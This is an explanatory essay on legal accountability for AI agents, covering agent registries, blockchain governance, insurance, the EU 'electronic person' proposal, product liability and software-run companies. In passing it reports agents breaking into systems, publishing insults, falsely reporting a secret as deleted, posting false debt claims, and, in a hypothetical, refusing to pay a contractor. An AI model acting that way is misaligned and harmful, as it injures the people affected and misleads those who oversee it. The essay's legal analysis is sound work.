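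An agent is easiest to trace when the responsible party comes forward, as OpenAI did in July 2026. It named its own models as the source of a break-in at Hugging Face, five days after Hugging Face had reported the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A registry would matter more when the operator wants to stay hidden.

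### One agent, from registration to lawsuit

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. They compare its central element to a licence plate, which means little to a passer-by but can be traced to the car's owner if something goes wrong.

Suppose Rosa writes an investment newsletter and has an agent buy research for it:

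1. Rosa registers the agent with a private registry, which records her as its principal.
2. The agent receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), a code that leads back to Rosa through the registry without revealing her name. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty sees a different code. Two researchers could not compare codes and discover that they have the same customer.
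3. The registry stores a profile of the agent. This covers the model it runs on, the tests it has undergone, the company that supplied it, its principal and what she has authorised it to do. Rosa lets it spend up to $10,000 at a time.
4. The agent commissions a $9,000 survey of coffee prices from Tomas, a freelance researcher. He could accept without checking anything, or confirm only that the identifier exists. Because the job will take him three weeks, he asks the registry whether the agent may spend that much, and it confirms the limit. He still does not know who Rosa is.
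5. Tomas delivers the survey. The agent has meanwhile found similar figures for $500, so it cancels his payment and ignores his emails.
6. A neutral third party has been keeping Rosa's name in what Hadfield and colleagues call a data escrow. Tomas shows a court what happened, the court orders the third party to release the name, and he sues her.

This design only identifies the responsible party. The agent gains no legal standing, and Rosa answers under ordinary contract law. If the registered principal were a judgment-proof company, Tomas could sue it but would collect no money. Hadfield and colleagues discuss legal personhood for agents separately and doubt that accountability requires it.

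They think the scheme could begin without new legislation, because much of the technology already exists. Businesses have started building registries for shopping agents. The credit bureau Experian launched one in April 2026 that binds a verified consumer to an agent and scores the agent on its behaviour, according to theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*.

Shops have a reason to use such a service because they want to know that they will get paid. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that attributing an agent's actions to a human or other legal entity can help establish trust. Shambaugh was not selling anything, and checks in the workshop's design are optional, so he would have benefited only if GitHub or the company hosting the agent's blog had required an identifier before letting the agent post.

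### Limited liability as a reward

Operators also need a reason to register, and Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, looks for one in company law. A company comes into existence when somebody registers it. Werbach would treat the registration of an agent as the same kind of act, which creates a new object in law. There would be three levels:

- Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can see it.
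- Standard registration creates what Werbach calls a "legal-governance object", with defined attributes, and offers legal protections to encourage people to register.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which guarantees payment up to a fixed sum, and a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read and which settles how the parties will resolve disputes.

The main reward for full registration is limited liability. Suppose Rosa fully registers her agent with a $50,000 bond, and the agent causes $200,000 in losses for which she would otherwise be liable. If the limit works as it does for a company, the victims collect $50,000 and Rosa owes them nothing more.

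The sanction is veil-piercing, in which a court disregards the owners' limited liability and makes them pay from their own assets. American courts occasionally do this to people who abuse a company, for example by emptying its accounts before a creditor can collect. Rosa would presumably lose her protection if she had registered the agent to commit fraud.

Werbach's scheme can name a responsible party and provide a fund, but only the bond guarantees that the fund contains money. If standard registration already brings limited liability, an operator could get that protection without putting up any money. According to Fortune (2026), Delaware's draft law for AI companies ties capital to limited liability.

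Even when the scheme works as intended, limited liability deprives Rosa's victims of $150,000 that she would otherwise have owed them. They might accept that loss if the alternative were an operator nobody could find. But the customers of most businesses already know whom to sue and can sue for the full amount. Offering those businesses limited liability would reward them for disclosing information they already disclose.

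### A global registry on a blockchain

*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Ethical Technology and Holistic Oversight System (ETHOS), the oldest and most elaborate of the three designs. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of the field, counts ETHOS among the first governance proposals with a technical architecture made for autonomous agents.

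ETHOS would keep a global registry on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers store, so that no single owner can quietly alter it. The registry would sort agents into four tiers according to their autonomy, the complexity of their decisions, their adaptability and the harm they could do:

| Risk | Examples | Treatment | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Mass surveillance, warfare | Ban | None, since the agent may not run |
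| High | Medical diagnosis, sentencing advice, financial management | Strict oversight, frequent audits, registration as a legal entity | Compulsory |
| Moderate | Customer service, education, workplace tools | Disclosure to users, checks on privacy and bias | Compulsory |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, smart devices | Self-certification | Optional |

The tiers would have done little to prevent the harms in the laboratory and on GitHub. Ash was a personal assistant and MJ Rathbun was a hobbyist's coding agent, so both might have started in the minimal tier with no insurance. The system can move an agent to a higher tier when it misbehaves, but that doesn't protect the first victim. Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that fixed tiers may oversimplify, because one agent can carry several kinds of risk or belong to a swarm.

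Monitoring would be largely automatic. Services called oracles would report on an agent's performance, and people called validators would check the reports. Validators would deposit digital tokens, which they would lose if they approved false information. Smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, would then compare the results with the rules and could withdraw an agent's certificates, fine its operator or freeze the agent.

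Governments, developers, auditors, ethicists, civil society groups and users would set those rules by vote, and an expert's vote would count for more in their own field. Together they would form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body that takes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain and has no conventional management. Disputes would go to online courts that recruit jurors from the public, and a smart contract would carry out the judgment.

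The registry alone would identify an agent and hold records about it. Chaffer and colleagues also imagine giving highly autonomous agents a limited legal status, like a company's, with compulsory insurance. The agent could then be liable for the damage it causes, which would shift the burden away from developers and operators. They offer this as a scenario for discussion and do not recommend using it yet.

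They also write that accountability rests "first" with developers and operators, which is hard to reconcile with shifting the burden to the agent. Perhaps the entity's insurer would compensate victims while regulators punished a developer for careless design. That division would be reasonable, but a court would need to know whether a victim could still sue the developer if the insurance ran out.

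### Who carries out the decision?

If ETHOS had existed in February 2026 and its jurors had ordered MJ Rathbun's operator to pay Shambaugh $5,000 and shut the agent down, a smart contract could have transferred any tokens the operator had deposited and marked the agent as banned. It could not have taken money from an ordinary bank account or switched off a program on a rented server.

Someone outside the blockchain would have to enforce the jurors' decision. GitHub could block the agent, the hosting company could close its server, or a national court could order payment. Experian's system already relies on an outside company. According to theCUBE Research, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, enforces the system's checks. ETHOS would therefore still need the governments and large companies whose power it is meant to limit. A national court might also hesitate to enforce the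 decision, because private tribunals usually bind only people who have agreed to use them.

Some blockchain registries deliberately make it difficult to remove an agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a technical standard for registering agents, offers each agent a "portable, censorship-resistant identifier". This could protect an honest operator from a government that dislikes its agent, but it would protect the operator of a dangerous agent just as well. Websites could still refuse to deal with an agent that had a bad reputation.

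A permanent record also preserves false reports. For example, Ash reported that Natalie's secret was gone when Chris could still read it, and a blockchain would have stored that report unchanged. Validators might have caught the error, but only if they had checked the mailbox.

The same difficulty affects identity. A paper published by the American Arbitration Association points out that a blockchain can show which cryptographic key signed a transaction, but not that the key belongs to a particular officer of a particular company. Somebody has to check a passport or a company record, and everyone else has to trust that person.

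Chaffer and colleagues acknowledge that much of their system is untested. They expect trouble getting countries to agree on standards and say parts of the system may be incompatible. They suggest starting with a pilot in a single industry, such as finance.

### Copies, hidden operators and privacy

Rosa's agent could copy itself fifty times to negotiate with fifty researchers at once. If every copy inherits the registration, anyone harmed by a copy can still find Rosa. Forks are harder because, if Rosa gives a copy to her brother and he changes its instructions, the registry has to name him as the new principal from that day. If the two agents later merge, the registry has to record both owners, and someone must decide who answers for what the combined agent does. Hadfield and colleagues say that a registry should track an agent's ancestry and permissions whether it lasts 20 milliseconds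 or 20 years, but they don't specify how.

Copying causes more trouble once an agent has its own money. If one $50,000 bond covers an agent and 999 copies, it provides $50 for each. Either each copy needs its own bond or the bond has to grow with the number of copies. Both rules require a way to count agents, which is part of the problem of thick identity.

**Operators who do not want to be found.** Limited liability would not have tempted the operator of MJ Rathbun to register, because a person nobody can identify already risks very little. Registering would have left the operator worse off. The operator could also have registered under a false name or paid a stranger to register instead.

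Developers cannot enforce registration alone. A company that rents out its model over the internet could refuse to serve unregistered agents. It could not do this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine, and delete any code that reports to a registry.

The checks therefore have to happen when an agent needs something from someone else. Hadfield and colleagues suggest asking for identification before an agent opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological materials. They worry that agents denied bank accounts would turn to cryptocurrency, where there is no identity check and nobody can reverse a payment. An agent needs only a free blog to publish insults, so it could do that without passing any of these checks.

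Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate in July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would have companies that supply consumer agents register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. In return, large platforms would have to give those agents access to their websites on the same terms as human users. The FTC could remove a company from the register for breaking the rules.

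According to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*, people could use the listed suppliers to establish that a human owns an agent. This looks like a better reward for registering than limited liability, because it takes nothing away from victims. It would also give a company like Perplexity less reason to disguise its agent as a human shopper. But the bill does not deal with agents that work through the user's own browser, as Comet's did, and an operator using free software may have no supplier to register. The bill also leaves open who bears the loss when a registered agent does something its user never authorised.

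**Privacy.** Some people have good reasons to hide their link to an agent. Rosa does not want rivals to know what she is researching, and a dissident may be using an agent to run a news service. Hackers and governments would want access to a database of all such links. Escrow reduces this danger by keeping the person's name separate from the agent's everyday identifier, but the protection depends on the court that can order disclosure. Escrow would have suited Shambaugh, who wanted the operator held accountable but feared starting a witch hunt.

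A more serious problem with ETHOS is that its audit trail would include the raw data behind each decision, which Chaffer and colleagues say could include medical records. They would encrypt sensitive information and use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that an agent passed a test without revealing the data. Even so, a record that nobody can delete is hard to reconcile with the right to erasure in European data protection law. It would be safer to keep the medical records elsewhere and put only a digital fingerprint of them on the blockchain.

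### Finding an insurer

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers offer it. When setting a price, they want to know how often AI agents cause losses and how large those losses are, but there are few past claims to learn from.

For years, ordinary business insurance policies did not mention AI and so covered it by default. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that lawyers call this "silent AI" and that it is ending. In November 2025, PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* relayed a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude liabilities arising from AI tools such as agents and chatbots.

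In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) describes three in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that normally includes defamation. A business with this exclusion would have to pay any claim itself if its agent falsely told the public that a customer was in debt, as happened to Arun. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers made for exclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

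Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that insurers covering cyberattacks were clarifying their policies more often than adding exclusions. If an agent causes an ordinary data breach, the policy will often pay. Coverage is less clear when a company lets an agent into its network to repair security flaws and the agent exploits one, exposing customers' data, because no outsider broke in and the agent had permission to be there. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns that a loss may go uncovered when several policies each cover only part of the risk.

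New firms are trying to fill the gap. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with a plan to test agents and charge less to insure the safer ones. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, says it was the first company to put such a policy for voice agents into effect, after its agents went through 5,835 tests. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (October 2026) described Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. According to Fenwick, such cover is still at an early stage and few businesses have it.

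Testing is a sensible but incomplete substitute for past claims. A simulation can show how often an agent gives customers wrong information, but not how many of those customers would sue or how much a court would award them. A registry might help by counting the agents in use and recording what goes wrong. Werbach hopes that better information would make insurance available and so encourage more operators to register. However, the first operators would have to register before there was much information to share.

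More data would not remove the danger of many agents failing together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. If the failures are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year, costing $1 million in total, and will seldom see more than 20. Now suppose all the agents run on the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that makes them all fail. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but a year in which the flaw occurs costs $100 million.

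Claims Journal reports that some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which a single model causes losses at many organisations. A law could cap what insurers pay, but someone else would then bear the rest of the loss.

If ETHOS required high-risk agents to carry insurance that nobody would sell, they could not run legally, and insurers would in effect decide which ones people could use. That may be tolerable for an agent that diagnoses patients. The rule would have less effect on operators who ignore it, as some motorists ignore the requirement to insure their cars. In Britain, motor insurers jointly fund a bureau that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. A similar fund for agents could compensate a victim like Shambaugh even if nobody found the operator, though insured operators would pay for it through their premiums.

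## The electronic person: proposed in Europe, refused there and in American states

ETHOS suggests that a highly autonomous agent might one day pay for the damage it causes, as a company does. The European Parliament had raised the same possibility in 2017, mainly for robots. Lawyers and engineers argued at length about its idea of an "electronic person", which Parliament had abandoned by 2020.

### What Parliament asked for

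The European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a non-binding resolution, on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. In it, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on liability for robots.

Paragraph 59 lists the options that Parliament wanted the Commission to consider. Slightly simplified, they are:

- (a) compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, bought by the producer or owner, as with cars;
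- (b) a compensation fund, which would pay where no insurance applied and might have other uses;
- (c) limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who pay into a fund or jointly insure the robot;
- (d) a choice between one general fund and a separate fund for each category of robot;
- (e) a public register linking each robot to its fund, and showing who contributes and how much the fund will pay for damage to property;
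- (f) a legal status, "in the long run", for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

Parliament asked for a study of the electronic person, and elsewhere in the resolution it accepted that for now "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

Its definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", so a delivery robot qualifies and MJ Rathbun, which was only software, presumably does not. Mocanu (2022) points out in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* that such a requirement excludes a whole range of software. The Commission would have had to widen the definition to cover most of today's LLM agents.

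Suppose a delivery robot swerves into a market stall and breaks €60,000 worth of ceramics. Under option (a), the owner's insurer pays. If the owner has no insurance, the fund pays under option (b), and the stallholder can use the register in option (e) to find out where to apply. Under option (f), the stallholder could sue the robot itself, but this would not get her any more money, because the payment would still have to come from an insurer, a fund or whatever the owner had put in the robot's account.

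### The argument for it

Parliament set out its reasoning in the resolution's preamble, roughly as follows:

1. The more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool in the hands of its manufacturer, owner or user.
2. The ordinary rules make a human pay if the victim can trace the damage to someone who could have foreseen and avoided it.
3. A robot that learns from its own experience will sometimes do things that nobody could have foreseen.
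4. Product liability does not fill the gap. The EU's 1985 directive covered only manufacturing defects, in Parliament's view, and the victim had to prove the defect and show that it caused the damage.
5. The existing rules will therefore sometimes fail to identify anyone who has to pay.
6. So the law may need a new category for such robots.

The first three steps closely resemble Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, applied to compensation instead of blame. The second step is the weak point, because Parliament concedes in the same passage that manufacturers, owners and users could be strictly liable. Strict liability does not depend on foresight, so the stallholder would only need to know whose robot it was. Even if the fifth step is right, the sixth does not follow, because insurance and a fund would compensate her without a new legal person.

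Parliament added that machines that choose their own trading partners and negotiate terms make the traditional rules of contract "inapplicable". This seems exaggerated. By then, American law had allowed electronic agents to make contracts for 17 years, and it attributes those contracts to the people and companies that use the agents.

Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021), in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, make a better case. They accept that strict liability can always make someone pay, but doubt that this is always fair. An AI system can cause a car crash or lose money in online trading even without a defect and under its owner's careful supervision, just as a competent human expert sometimes makes a mistake. Unlimited liability may be too harsh on the owner if the loss is unexpectedly large, and placing it on producers may discourage them from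 making useful systems.

One solution is to set aside a separate pool of assets to pay the system's debts. A company can already provide this, but Novelli and colleagues expect that setting one up for every autonomous system would be expensive and inefficient. Giving the system its own legal personality might achieve the same result more cheaply. The argument is coherent, but its purpose is to limit what owners pay, whereas Parliament had worried that nobody would compensate victims.

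### An empty defendant

In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter asking the Commission to reject the idea. More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics had signed by April, according to Euronews (2018), and RENFORCE Blog (2018) counted 257 signatures by 8 June. The signatories called the electronic person "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and thought science fiction had distorted Parliament's view of what robots can do.

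The signatories mainly argued that the law had no suitable model for the new status. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, they said that a status modelled on a human being's would give the robot human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship. A status modelled on a company's would require human beings to represent and direct the robot, according to the translation in UP' Magazine. The signatories also rejected the trust as a model, because a trust needs a trustee.

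The worry about human rights is the weaker part of the objection, because Parliament had asked about a duty to pay for damage, and a company can owe money without being a citizen. Saudi Arabia did grant citizenship to a robot called Sophia later in 2017, but Novelli, Floridi and Sartor describe this as largely symbolic in *AI as Legal Persons*.

The point about representation is more serious. When the stallholder sues, someone has to receive the court papers, instruct a lawyer and decide whether to settle. An LLM agent could draft the defence, but it might be switched off before the hearing, and its owner would have little reason to keep it running. The law could provide for a human representative, but a human would then still have to explain the accident.

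Critics of the proposal, including Bryson and co-authors in 2017, also warned that manufacturers and developers could use the robot to shield themselves from liability, as Novelli and colleagues recount in the same chapter. Suppose a courier firm owns 200 robots, each a legal person with €10,000 in its account. One injures a pedestrian, who wins €300,000 in court. She collects only €10,000, and the firm keeps its profits. The firm would then have a reason to send robots on its most dangerous routes, because it would have to pay the full amount if an employee caused the accident.

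Veil-piercing would probably not help her, because the courier firm would only have used the robots as the law allowed. If the robot had no owner, a court would have nobody behind it to hold liable.

A court can imprison a person for fraud even if she has no money left, but it has no comparable way to punish a robot with an empty account. Fining a robot that still had money would leave less for its victims, and destroying it would mainly hurt its owner.

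Lawmakers have previously created defendants that could not pay. The International Tin Council, which governments set up to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing large debts to banks and metal traders. The creditors sued the member states, which could easily have paid, but in 1989 the House of Lords held that the debts belonged to the Council alone because it was a separate legal person. The creditors would have been much better off if the states had traded in their own names.

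### Companies and partial persons

One obvious reply is that companies already pose the same problems. Nobody can imprison a company, and some companies exist mainly to keep their owners' assets away from creditors. Legal systems tolerate this because companies are useful.

*AI as Legal Persons* argues that the usefulness of corporate personality does not carry over to AI systems. Corporate personality lets investors with a common purpose pool their money in a business, and it is harder to identify a similar group behind an AI system. The courier firm can raise money by selling its own shares, so it does not need its robots to be legal persons. The comparison with companies shows that an electronic person is legally possible, but a legislature would have to provide substitutes for company law's safeguards, such as public accounts and officers with duties.

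Another reply is that lawmakers could grant only part of the status. The 2021 paper by Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, like Kurki, treats personality as divisible. Its example is an unborn child in Italy, who is not a person under the civil code but whose injuries can still lead to an award of damages.

Novelli and colleagues suggest that an AI system could acquire a status of its own gradually:

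1. The system meets set standards of safety, reliability and transparency.
2. The law recognises the contracts it makes, although the resulting rights and duties may still belong to its owner or user.
3. The law caps what the owner or user can owe because of the system.
4. If owners and users eventually risk only the resources they have committed to the system, it has come close to full legal personality.

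They do not say which systems should go through these stages. They also expect an agent's legal status to differ between countries and between branches of law. An agent might count as a person for contracts but not for crimes, or in Italy but not in Germany, which would cause difficulties if it dealt with customers in both countries.

Mocanu examines the German concept of *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. A German company that has been founded but not yet registered can already hold certain rights and duties. An AI agent could have a similar status, limited to what its job requires. For instance, a purchasing agent might be able to hold an account, buy office chairs and be sued if it doesn't pay for them. Lawmakers would add each power because the agent needed it, so they would not have to justify leaving out other rights, such as the right to a holiday. Mocanu prefers to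 call legal personality a gradient, since the kinds of rights matter as well as the number. She also relays the argument that a victim would find it easier to sue one AI system than a chain of suppliers in several countries.

Partial personality is a good answer to the fear that robots would claim human rights, but it does not ensure that an agent can pay its debts. The purchasing agent can still owe €50,000 for chairs and have only €200, however carefully the legislature has chosen its powers. A cap on the owner's liability would leave the seller worse off, unless insurance or a fund paid the difference.

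### What Europe did instead

The Commission did not take up the electronic person. It lacked the power to create one anyway, according to the 2021 paper, because each member state decides who counts as a person in its own law. The expert group the Commission appointed also opposed legal personality. As *AI as Legal Persons* describes it, the group's report called for strict liability for high-risk AI, compulsory insurance for some systems, and a rule that shifts responsibility to the operator if the system's logs are missing.

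In October 2020 Parliament reversed its position and found "no need" to give AI systems legal personality (quoted in Mocanu). It proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. Operators of other systems would be presumed at fault unless they could show otherwise. Mocanu considers this too generous to operators and the AI industry.

The Commission's own proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, was more modest. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew it in its 2025 work programme. Baeyaert attributes the withdrawal to disagreement among member states and resistance from companies that feared lawsuits and limits on innovation. Victims who want to prove carelessness must therefore rely on national law, which differs between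 countries.

Two EU laws remain. The AI Act of 2024 regulates "providers" (roughly, the developers) and "deployers" (the operators). Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, and design it to keep logs and let people override or stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act also mentions automation bias, one of the problems with Mei's approvals in the Singapore example.

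The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on practices such as manipulative AI have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

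These dates matter little for an agent that posts something harmful, because answering complaints and contributing code are not on the list of high-risk uses. Providers of such agents do have a lighter duty to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and the operator of MJ Rathbun might have been one of them. A breach of the Act can lead to a large fine, but the Act gives the victim no right to damages.

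### A harmful post under the product rules

The other law, the Product Liability Directive of 2024, does provide compensation. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

The new directive addresses much of the fourth step in Parliament's argument. It treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and makes the manufacturer liable without fault if the product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. When judging safety, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a victim may only have to show that a defect was likely.

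Suppose that Arun, whose broadband company's agent falsely told a public forum that he owed three months' bills, lives in France. The company bought the agent from a developer that launched it in January 2027. Arun sues the developer, and the court agrees that an agent which confuses two customers is defective. What he can recover depends on the kind of loss:

| Arun's loss | Does the directive cover it? |
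|---|---|
| A client reads the post and cancels a contract | No, because this is a purely financial loss |
| People think less of him | No, not by itself |
| The post reveals his bank details | No, not by itself |
| He develops depression that a doctor diagnoses | Yes, including treatment and lost earnings |
| The agent also deletes his family photographs | Yes, because they are private data |
| The agent also deletes his business records | No, because he used them for work |

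The directive does not cover the losses in the first two rows, which are the ones a false post is most likely to cause. Arun can claim lost income if he is too ill to work, but not if his clients leave because they believe the post. The directive extends rules written for defective physical products, and its list of losses still reflects that. He would instead have to sue for defamation under French law, or seek damages under data protection law for the misuse of his personal information.

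The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers. The broadband company would be liable if it had developed the agent for its own use or substantially modified it, but not merely for running it. The directive would have helped Shambaugh even less. It excludes free software that developers supply outside commercial activity, which may well describe OpenClaw. He could have tried suing a company that supplied one of the models, but only if the attack had made him ill or caused some other loss the directive covers.

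The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have been more useful to Arun. It covered fault-based claims for any kind of loss that national law recognises, so it might have helped him prove that the broadband company's carelessness cost him a client. The EU also did not adopt the insurance and fund that Parliament had listed alongside the electronic person. The new directive allows, but does not require, member states to set up funds for victims who cannot find a solvent defendant.

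### American bans

At least three American states have ruled out legal personality for AI by statute:

- **Idaho (2022):** AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho".
- **North Dakota (2023):** the state's general legal definition of a "person" excludes AI.
- **Utah (2024):** a government body "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in", AI.

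The legislators had more than AI in mind. Utah's list also includes plants, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects. The laws followed campaigns in several countries to give legal rights to rivers and other parts of nature.

The bans probably change little in the short term, because American courts were unlikely to make an AI system a legal person on their own. *AI as Legal Persons* cites an analysis of American cases on artificial entities, which found that courts most often relied on whether a statute conferred personhood (45% of the time). No statute does so for AI. The bans do stop city councils and state agencies from recognising AI personhood, which some might otherwise have done as a symbolic gesture. A future legislature can repeal them.

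As worded, the state laws mostly would not stop someone from setting up a company and letting AI run it, because the company is the legal person and the software has no legal standing. Idaho's law, for example, forbids granting personhood to AI, but registering a company with an AI system in charge of its bank account does not make the AI a legal person.

An AI might be unable to hold office in a North Dakota company, because company statutes often require a director or manager to be a "person" and the state's definition could exclude software. A human manager could still follow the AI's instructions. A Utah official might refuse to register a company with no humans in it, arguing that registration would "recognize" an AI system as a person under another name. That argument is weaker if the company was formed in another state, since states normally accept each other's companies.

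A legislature that wanted to prevent AI-run companies would have to regulate company management directly. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would deny AI legal personality and also bar AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers.

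## Companies without human managers: the memberless company and Argentina's bill

Ohio's bill would keep AI systems out of company management, but existing American law may already allow a company with no owners to be run by software. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explained in 2014 how someone could set one up. In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government asked Argentina's Congress to explicitly allow companies run by AI.

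### Forming a company and leaving it

Bayern's method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business. Its owners, known as members, decide how it works in a contract called the operating agreement. The law gives them wide freedom over its terms.

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, began with the observation that Bitcoin lets software receive and spend money without a bank. One of his examples is a program that stores backup copies of customers' data, collects the fees and rents its own disk space. Suppose Helen has written such a program and wants it to carry on without her:

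1. She forms an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the program decides. If the program accepts a customer's order, the company has made a contract.
3. She adds a clause that keeps the company going even if it has no members.
4. She gives the company the program, the server contract and $30,000.
5. She withdraws.

The company is still a legal person. It can own servers, hire people and sue a customer who doesn't pay. The program has no legal standing of its own and doesn't need any, because its decisions count as the company's.

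The second step is the most important. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) argues that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of an algorithm. A lease that ties the rent to an inflation index already does this on a small scale, because the formula determines what the tenant owes. Helen's agreement extends the idea to everything the company does. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) argues that the method works however intelligent the software is, so a simple program that orders stock for vending machines would be enough.

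Bayern suggests that some people would give up the profits, as Helen does, because they enjoy the technical challenge, and that others would do so because they want a cheap service that doesn't need to earn anything for its owners. He compares the result to a non-profit organisation that needs very little human supervision.

### The 90-day rule

Many states' laws dissolve an LLC that has lost all its members. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that several states had adopted by 2014, does so after 90 consecutive days without members. It allows this gap because a company can lose its members for innocent reasons. In Bayern's example, the last surviving parent in a family company dies, and the children have 30 days to decide whether to take over.

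Bayern answers that Helen can opt out of the 90-day rule. The rules that the model law bars an operating agreement from changing include a court's power to dissolve a company for fraud or oppression, but not the 90-day rule. That rule therefore seems to apply only where the members have not agreed otherwise, and Helen's third step replaces it.

This reading is plausible, though Bayern concedes that the omission may be an oversight. A judge might hesitate to conclude that the drafters had allowed ownerless companies by leaving one item off a list. It is also unclear who could complain if the company stopped following the program, because no member is left to enforce the agreement.

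Some critics expect courts to find a way to block such companies, whatever the statutes say. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, rejects several versions of this prediction, including the idea that judges will fear robots taking over the world.

His more persuasive reply is that the last member hardly matters. In a post on an Oxford University law blog, Bayern (2019) gives the example of a company whose one remaining human member has promised by contract never to alter the operating agreement. Another company could have thousands of members who may act only unanimously, and so in practice never act. The 90-day rule would not apply to either company, and the software would be just as free. Two companies could even become each other's only member. A court that applied the rule strictly would therefore stop only the simplest version of the scheme.

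A powerless member is still of some use to a victim, because a court can at least question her. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, 2026) proposes that humans own AI-run companies, partly so that each AI action can be traced to a person.

### When the company owes money

Suppose Helen's program deletes a clinic's patient records two years after she leaves. The clinic loses $400,000 and the company has $45,000. The clinic can sue the company like any other, but it will collect at most $45,000.

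The clinic might also sue Helen. Bayern points out that an LLC shields members from debts they would owe merely because they are members, but everyone remains liable for their own wrongs. If Helen never tested how the program deletes files, the clinic could claim that she was negligent. In California, AB 316 would stop her from arguing that the program acted autonomously. If she was careful, the clinic would probably have to bear the remaining $355,000 itself.

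Bayern sees a drawback in leaving the developer liable. A selfish developer has little reason to form a company and may release the program without one, which leaves victims with no company to sue. To encourage developers to use LLCs, he suggests that future statutes could treat the harm as the company's wrong rather than the developer's. Werbach's offer of limited liability to people who register their agents has a similar purpose, and both proposals carry the same risk for victims. The clinic would gain a defendant with $45,000 but could lose its claim against Helen, even if she had been careless.

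Bayern's other suggestion looks better for victims. A state could allow memberless companies on condition that they pay an annual fee, provide an electronic address for court papers, and pay any judgment against them or stop operating. In 2014 he thought software was probably not yet good enough to respond properly to a lawsuit, though it could hire a lawyer. An LLM agent can now read a legal claim and look for a lawyer who handles such cases, so this obstacle is smaller than it was.

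The threat of closure gives a company worth $1 million a good reason to pay a $400,000 judgment, but a company with only $45,000 could not pay the judgment and would have to close. Anyone with a copy of its program could start another company the next day, so the state would also need to require capital or insurance from the beginning.

### Crime and competition between states

The law professor Lynn LoPucki takes a much darker view. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) defines these as legal entities with no human controllers, and expects them to do best at first in crime, terrorism and other antisocial activities, where they have the greatest advantage over organisations that humans control. Unlike a program, the members of a human fraud ring fear prison and may testify against each other. LoPucki adds that a program can use a company's identity to conceal that it is software while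 it trades and accumulates wealth.

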